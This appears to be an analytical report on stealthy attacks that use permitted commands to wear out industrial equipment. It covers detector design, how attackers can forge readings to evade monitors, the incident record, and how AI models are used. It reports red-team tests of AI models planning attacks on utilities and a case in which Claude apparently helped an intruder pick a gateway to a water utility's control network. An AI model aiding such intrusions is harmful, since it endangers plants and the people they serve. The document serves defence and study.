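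### How much harm can a detector still permit?

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) judge a detector by how much harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time, compared with the average time between false alarms. If two detectors give false alarms equally often, the better one permits less harm. Researchers often use the share of attacks caught instead, but Urbina and colleagues object that an attacker who knows the threshold can always stay just below it, so that share would be zero.

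In a room-sized water treatment plant, researchers compared two tests for detecting attacks. In one experiment, the attacker reported a falsely low water level so that a tank would keep filling. To make it overflow, the attacker had to hide a rise of 0.3 metres. A stateless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A stateful test could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

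In another experiment, the attacker falsified the acidity reading so that a pump would add too much acid. Below a pH of 5, the water damages the plant's membranes, pipes and sensors. The attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that level undetected when the detector used the most detailed model, and less than three minutes when it used a simpler linear model. Even the best detector could only delay the attacker and give operators more time.

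Urbina and colleagues also studied network data from a large US water utility. Models that used related signals together left less room for false readings than models of single signals. In a simulation of a power grid with a simple controller, an attacker who altered the commands could hold the grid's frequency away from 60 Hz. A controller that also responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large.

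They also attacked one of the testbed's real pumps, making it ignore commands to switch off, and only the stateful test detected this. They did not try an undetected attack on the real pumps because it would have required switching the pumps on and off rapidly, which would have damaged them. A detector that is good at preventing an overflow might therefore permit an attack that destroys the pumps. The method lets designers choose which harm to measure, so designers concerned about wear could count pump starts or estimate fatigue damage instead of measuring the water level.

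Aftabi and colleagues measure harm by how much sooner the equipment fails. In their simulations, the worst undetected attack brought failure forward by almost 19% more than a random attack did. Their method could help a plant decide which sensors and controllers to protect first.

### The cost of false alarms

One false alarm every 170 minutes is more than eight a day. If a plant had 50 such detectors and each alarm took 15 minutes to check, the staff would spend about 106 hours a day on false alarms. A rate that is acceptable for one tank may therefore be too high for a whole site, though there seem to be no public figures on what these false alarms cost real plants.

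Feng, Lan and Shang (2025), in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that a flood of alarms can make staff stop trusting a detector. This can happen when designers assume random disturbances follow a bell curve but large ones are more common than that curve predicts. Their method needs only a sample of past disturbances to look for the detector that permits the least harm from undetected attacks, while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate for every pattern of disturbances reasonably close to the sample. They tested it on a simulated three-tank process. The method does not cover attacks that leave no trace in the residual.

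An automatic response doesn't have to wait for a person, but it makes false alarms more serious. Urbina and colleagues argue that the response must keep the plant safe even when the alarm is false. Shutting down a centrifuge, for example, can damage it because it passes through its critical speeds as it slows.

### How long can an undetected attack last?

In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli calculate how long a plant can stay safe during an unnoticed attack. In their model, the attacker can alter every command and reading, but only during some periods. Between those periods, the defender regains control, for example by reloading the control software from a trusted copy.

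The calculation uses a measure of how far the plant has moved from its normal state. Suppose an undetected attack can increase this measure by at most 10% in each time step, and normal control reduces it by at least 20%. Two steps of attack followed by two of normal control multiply it by at most

1.1² × 0.8² = 0.77,

so the plant recovers. Eight steps of attack followed by two of normal control could multiply it by 1.37, and the deviation could grow with every round.

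Griffioen and colleagues compared the same two schedules on a model of four connected water tanks. When two steps of attack alternated with two of normal control, the tanks had at least a 99% probability of not overflowing. Their method could not guarantee this with eight steps of attack at a time. They also simulated the longest attacks rated safe under the method, and no tank overflowed in 1,000 trials.

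The detector had a false-alarm rate of 1%. It checked the readings every two seconds, so about 432 checks a day would raise a false alarm in normal operation. Many of these would come in clusters, because each check covers the last ten readings.

The method suits a tank, whose level returns to normal when the attack stops, but a fatigue crack does not shrink during periods of normal control. To protect a part from fatigue, the defender would have to limit the part's total time under attack over its whole life.

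### Why monitoring should be independent of the controller

The guarantee for the tanks also assumes that malicious software can't alter the detector. Even an intact detector can fail if the attacker can alter all the data it receives. Griffioen and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the plant well can calculate the effect of the false commands and subtract it from the readings. The altered readings then look exactly like normal operation, as the replayed readings did at Natanz.

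At least some sensors should therefore send their readings by a route that the controller can't change. They need their own wiring, computer and user accounts, and preferably a one-way data link. A separate device should also record the commands, as close to the actuator as possible, because a compromised controller can log one command and send another. Plants need to keep these records for as long as the damage takes to appear, which can be two years for a slow-growing crack.

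Griffioen and colleagues also describe watermarking, a way to test whether readings are genuine. The defender adds small, secret, random changes to the commands and checks that their effects appear in the readings. If an attacker replays old readings, those effects will be missing. On equipment that wears with every movement, the changes must be small enough not to cause noticeable wear.

### Instruments that are too slow

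An instrument must also be fast enough to record the movement that does the damage. Suppose a valve moves from 40% open to 60% and back once a minute, and the plant's database stores its position once a minute. Every stored value will be the same, although the valve goes through 1,440 cycles a day. To record a cycle properly, an instrument must take more than two readings per cycle.

Grid operators have this problem with oscillating loads. Most rely on phasor measurement units, which calculate the size and phase of the voltage and current and typically report them 30 to 120 times a second. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, available from the grid-measurement group NASPI, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) found that more frequent reports aren't always enough, because filters inside the units also weaken fast oscillations.

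In tests, a commercial unit that reported 60 times a second measured a 5 Hz oscillation correctly but understated the size of an 8 Hz one by 9%. It understated a 27 Hz oscillation by between 72% and nearly 100%, depending on the settings. In slides on the same work, Chatterjee says the standard for these units guarantees their accuracy only up to 2 or 5 Hz. The torsional modes of steam turbines are mostly above 15 Hz.

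For the 2024 oscillation in Texas, the phasor unit recorded 25 MW and a faster recorder at the same location recorded 50 MW. Chatterjee and colleagues also attribute this difference to the phasor unit. But if the 50 MW figure comes from the tests a week later, the oscillation itself may have grown.

These errors matter even more for fatigue, because the damage rises as a power of the oscillation's size. With an exponent of 4, an oscillation that appears at half its true size seems to do a sixteenth of the damage. In one simulation, a unit reporting 60 times a second showed a 20 Hz oscillation at a fifth of its true size, which would make the damage seem 625 times smaller.

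A slow instrument can also make a load appear to comply with a limit when it doesn't. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a simulated 4.8 MW oscillation at 20 Hz against Long Island's limit of 3.5 MW. Recordings of the voltage and current waveforms revealed the violation, but phasor measurements did not, even at 120 reports a second. Long Island's rule already requires waveform recordings, but another operator that relied on phasor measurements could miss such a violation.

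Many substations have waveform recorders, but these usually save data only when a sudden disturbance triggers them. A steady oscillation may be too small to trigger them. Sending every waveform to a control centre would overload most utilities' communication links, so it is more practical to analyse the waveforms at the substation and send only the results.

### Sabotage or ordinary wear?

An engineer can rarely tell from a worn part who or what wore it out. If a valve seal that normally lasts four years at 40 movements a day, or about 58,000 movements, fails after 150 days, the engineer can compare the controller's log with a separate counter on the valve.

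| Movements in the log | Movements on the counter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6,000 | A faulty seal or harsh operating conditions |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | The commands wore out the seal |
| 6,000 | 60,000 | An incomplete or falsified log, or commands from somewhere else |

If the commands caused the wear, the engineer still has to find out why they were sent. A badly tuned controller usually leaves a consistent pattern that engineers can reproduce from its settings. Sabotage is more likely if the commands came from an unexpected account, served no production purpose, or came from a program that differs from the approved copy. Forged readings are stronger evidence of sabotage, because poor tuning doesn't produce them.

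Detectors that only look for unusual correlations are not much help in catching the damage in time. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) notes that they often have high false-alarm rates and can't identify the root cause. It proposes a model of which parts of a plant affect which others, and reports better results on 41 attacks in data from a water treatment testbed.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for software that manages small energy sources such as solar panels and household batteries. The method compares the same measurement at the field instrument, in the network message and in the software's log. If the message differs from the instrument's reading, someone may have altered it on the way. If all three agree on an abnormal value, the likely cause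 is an equipment fault. If they agree but the software then calculates something unexpected from the value, an attacker may have corrupted the software's memory.

The method identified the cause correctly in four test cases. In a fifth, an attacker slightly altered a message during a real equipment fault, and the method wrongly attributed the whole incident to false data. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. For within-envelope attacks, the opposite mistake, diagnosing an attack as an equipment fault, is more worrying. The method would probably make this mistake if an intruder sent harmful commands through the normal channels, because all the records would be consistent.

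Investigating such a case requires people who often work in different departments. A maintenance technician can tell how the part failed, a process engineer knows which movements production required, and a security analyst can trace where the commands came from. Ahsan and colleagues report that teams in their industry already combine physical and computer evidence, but mostly by hand, which is slow.

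A plant can't do this full comparison for every worn seal, but it could do it for parts that fail well before their expected life, or for several similar parts that fail close together. The owner of a generator damaged by someone else's load has a harder task, because the relevant command records belong to another company. The owner would need that company's cooperation, or measurements from the grid operator fast enough to capture the oscillation.

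## How likely are such attacks, and does AI change that?

Attacks that use only permitted commands to damage equipment are probably very rare, and there seems to be no confirmed case of one breaking a machine. Attackers did use some permitted commands at Natanz and at an Israeli food plant in 2026. AI is making it easier to find industrial controllers and write software to attack them, but there is little public evidence on whether it also helps attackers work out which commands would damage a particular machine.

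### The public record

Most cyberattacks with physical effects stop production without breaking anything. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences for industry, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes delays and outages as well as damage. At least 23 of the 57 involved ransomware, which makes a company's data unusable until it pays. Ransomware can halt a factory without reaching its controllers, for example by disabling the computers that process orders.

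Attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) doubled from seven to 14. Peterson (2026) objects in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* that percentages mean little with such small numbers. State attacks fell from six to three, while hacktivist attacks rose from one to 11. In one, hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam after getting in through controls exposed to the internet.

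Confirmed damage to machinery is much rarer. In 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that intruders had caused massive damage at an unnamed steelworks, where control failures had left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. Reed (2023) mentions an attack on a metals company that caused a fire and damaged equipment.

| Case | Damage | What is known about the commands |
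|---|---|---|
| Natanz, about 2007 to 2010 | Centrifuge rotors, in disputed numbers | Most broke the plant's limits, but the slowdown run used ordinary speeds |
| German steelworks, reported in 2014 | Plant connected with a blast furnace | The official account gives no details |
| Metals company, reported in 2023 | Fire and damaged equipment | Reed gives no details |
| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Three compressors | The intruder combined ordinary valve movements with altered safety limits |

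The food plant is the clearest recent example. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that engineers arrived in May to find the cold rooms warming up. An intruder had changed setpoints and safety limits, switched motorised valves to manual and left them fully open, and locked the staff out by changing a password. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and the engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

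Operators sometimes have good reason to open a valve by hand, so that command was probably acceptable on its own. But the intruder had also erased the controller's configuration, including the inputs that report faults, so the compressors may have lost protection that would have stopped them in time. The attack was only partly within the plant's limits, and the damage was sudden. Natanz is the only confirmed case with signs that the attackers wanted slow wear.

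Other cases are disputed or unclear. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that hackers had caused a 2008 explosion on an oil pipeline in Turkey. Kurdish militants had claimed responsibility when it happened, and later reporting cast doubt on Bloomberg's account. In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the type of plant and the devices involved are still unknown.

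The attacks on generator shafts using batteries or rented computers remain hypothetical. So does any harm from ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) confirms that the malware can't activate because of a programming error in its location check. Darktrace, another security company, thinks a working version could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure. However, Help Net Security explains that the function meant to raise them only adds text to a file, so the malware's makers would have had to fix more than the location check.

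### Would anyone recognise slow damage?

The public record would probably miss most slow damage. Ginter and colleagues count only deliberate attacks that they can confirm with high confidence, and they exclude equipment failures. These rules are sensible, but a pump worn out early by malicious commands would look like an equipment failure. Even for the attacks they counted, 65% of the public reports were too vague to show how the attack affected operations.

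People can easily mistake sabotage for an accident, as a recent case in Poland shows. On 29 December 2025 an attacker stopped several controllers at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, which shut down a steam turbine. Maintenance was under way, so the owner assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the national response team suspected an attack because it knew of similar events. Attackers had hit 30 renewable energy sites and a larger heat and power plant the same day.

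The investigation took more than three months. The staff had erased the controllers' logs when they restored the machines, and the attacker had wrecked the device used to enter the network. The attacker had also connected to two variable-speed motor drives, but investigators couldn't determine whether the attacker had done anything to them. A bearing that fails a year after the harmful commands would be even harder to explain than this sudden shutdown, and there might be no other attack on the day it failed to arouse suspicion.

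Hidden sabotage can also go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security describes fast16, a program whose main components date from 2005. Researchers uncovered it only about 20 years later. It falsified the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, without giving the engineers any sign of a problem. It attacked calculations rather than machinery, so it isn't an example of hidden wear.

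Pumps, valves and bearings constantly fail for ordinary reasons, and almost all worn parts are probably the result of normal use. Gaps in the record make the true number of hidden attacks on machinery uncertain, but they are not evidence that such attacks are common.

### Does it take a state to do it?

Many specialists think such attacks are rare because few attackers have the knowledge they require. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller is easy, but knowing which command will destroy a compressor requires an understanding of refrigeration. It overstates the point when it attributes the whole difference between the food plant case and ZionSiphon to such knowledge, because ZionSiphon failed first through a programming error. But the unfinished function suggests that ZionSiphon's makers also lacked the knowledge or patience to attack the process itself.

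Slow damage demands even more of an attacker. Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. The pressure attack was also so closely tailored to Natanz that Iran's later changes to the number of centrifuges and stages would have made it useless. An attacker who wants to wear out a machine has to keep access while the damage accumulates, which could take almost two years for the pressure vessel described earlier, and a routine change at the plant can spoil the plan during that time.

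The attacker also needs to know whether the attack is working. A wrecked compressor is obvious, but ordinary control data rarely show how far a crack has grown.

Langner argues that attackers without a state's resources could carry out an attack like Stuxnet on infrastructure. Stuxnet needed those resources because its target was secret and unusual, but many power stations and chemical plants use standard products. An engineer who knows one such plant can apply most of that knowledge to another. Langner suggests that attackers could hire these engineers, who often have modest pay and unpleasant shifts, instead of teaching hackers about plants. Once a skilled person has designed an attack, others could reuse it as a software tool.

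Langner also estimates that "well over 50%" of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a shorter article in which Langner adds that most of this money went into the pressure attack, including the test cascade. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery could avoid much of that expense. Langner gives no calculation for the figure, and the real budget isn't public, so the figure is best treated as an expert's guess.

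Even if the estimate is right, it suggests that quick, open attacks cost less than slow ones. An attack that needs months must usually stay hidden for months, and hiding was the expensive part of Stuxnet. The saving would be larger at a plant where nobody monitors wear, because permitted commands might attract little attention there even if the attacker forged no readings.

In 2013 Langner expected that sophisticated physical attacks would "almost definitely occur in the wake of Stuxnet". Few have been confirmed since, which counts against the idea that they would soon become common. But the small number doesn't show that only states could carry them out. The food plant attack doesn't show whether attackers without state support could do so, because its attacker may have had such support.

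Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* says that for decades intruders entered industrial networks mostly to spy. Ginter and colleagues think states use whichever method achieves their aim with the fewest resources, and therefore have abilities they haven't yet revealed. That is plausible but hard to check. A preference for such methods would also explain why slow damage is rare, since an attacker can usually stop a plant sooner and with fewer resources by disabling its computers.

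### What AI has changed

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens S7 controllers, the product family that Stuxnet had targeted. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), says the attackers look for poorly protected controllers on the internet and disguise their tools as ordinary monitoring software. The tools can read and change a controller's contents. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

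The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring plants and preparing for later disruption. They list equipment damage as a possible result, for example from running machines in the wrong sequence or outside their design limits, but report no cases of it. They don't discuss slow damage from permitted commands.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the advisory followed intrusions at dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states. Officials suspected Iranian involvement in those intrusions, but the advisory doesn't identify who is behind the activity it describes. Sabin reports that hackers affected water pressure in some towns, which led to precautionary boil-water notices. There seems to be no public report of damaged pipes or pumps.

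In October the security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models. It gave the models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan attacks with specific objectives. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) gives the results from 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
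|---|---|
| Three most successful models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores came from poor planning or something else, such as refusals to help. It used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software could have improved their results. However, the models received the target information instead of having to find it, and they produced plans rather than attacking working equipment.

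*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved by a roughly constant amount each time the available computing power grew by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may understate what attackers can do now.

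AI has also helped in at least one real attempt to reach industrial controls. An intruder in the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal. Help Net Security reports that the AI model Claude identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything beyond the gateway.

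### Can AI supply knowledge of the process?

The Monterrey case shows that an inexperienced attacker can use a model to identify which computer is the gateway to equipment such as pumps. Recognising the gateway is very different from knowing what would break the pumps, so Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that this supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept damaging attacks rare.

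The August advisory is stronger evidence about access to controllers. It also describes attackers reading controller data to understand the plants, and SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites Dragos's finding that intruders were mapping control loops in 2025. Such data could reveal setpoints, limits and the order in which machines start, but not normally a shaft's endurance limit or a weld's remaining life, which even the owner may not know.

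Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that once the exploration is done, causing a physical effect "is cheap". That may be true of stopping a pump, but damaging one slowly also requires estimating how it wears and having enough time for the wear to build up. Frenos sells security testing for industrial plants, so both its October research and Proctor's comment come from a source with a commercial interest in the subject.

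No public test seems to have measured whether AI can predict which permitted commands would shorten a particular machine's life, so we can't say how much easier AI has made it for attackers to identify them. A capable model can explain textbook material on fatigue, resonance and refrigeration and combine it with stolen plant data. This would probably help most with standard equipment, for which manuals and examples are easy to find, and less where the answer depends on unrecorded repairs or measurements that nobody has made.

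### Where to spend money first

Slow damage matters most where a machine is expensive, hard to replace and already close to its limits, such as a large generator that can take months to repair. The risk is also greater where one remote service controls many similar machines, such as a fleet of grid batteries. An attacker or a faulty controller could wear them all out at around the same time, and there might not be enough spares.

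For many other plants, simpler attacks are a greater worry. Amir Preminger of the security company Claroty told Calcalist that attackers are "still using simple methods", and mentioned a supermarket that lost its stock when intruders let the refrigerators warm up. In Poland, the attacker entered the smaller heating plant through a device that still had its default password. Taking controllers off the internet, changing default passwords and keeping tested backups would make both quick and slow attacks harder.

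Spare controllers also matter. Ginter and colleagues warn that attackers can make control devices permanently unusable, and that manufacturers no longer sell many of the older models. If a plant loses most of its controllers at once, it may have to stop for weeks or months while engineers install and program a newer type, even if its pumps and turbines are undamaged.

Protection against slow damage can be worthwhile even if attacks are unlikely, because it also catches accidents. Suppose a plant's owner estimates that malicious slow damage has a 0.01% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. If a badly tuned controller has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing the same damage, it adds $40,000 a year to that loss. A wear budget or an independent vibration monitor would then pay for itself mainly by preventing accidents, so the owner could justify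 it without knowing how likely an attack is.
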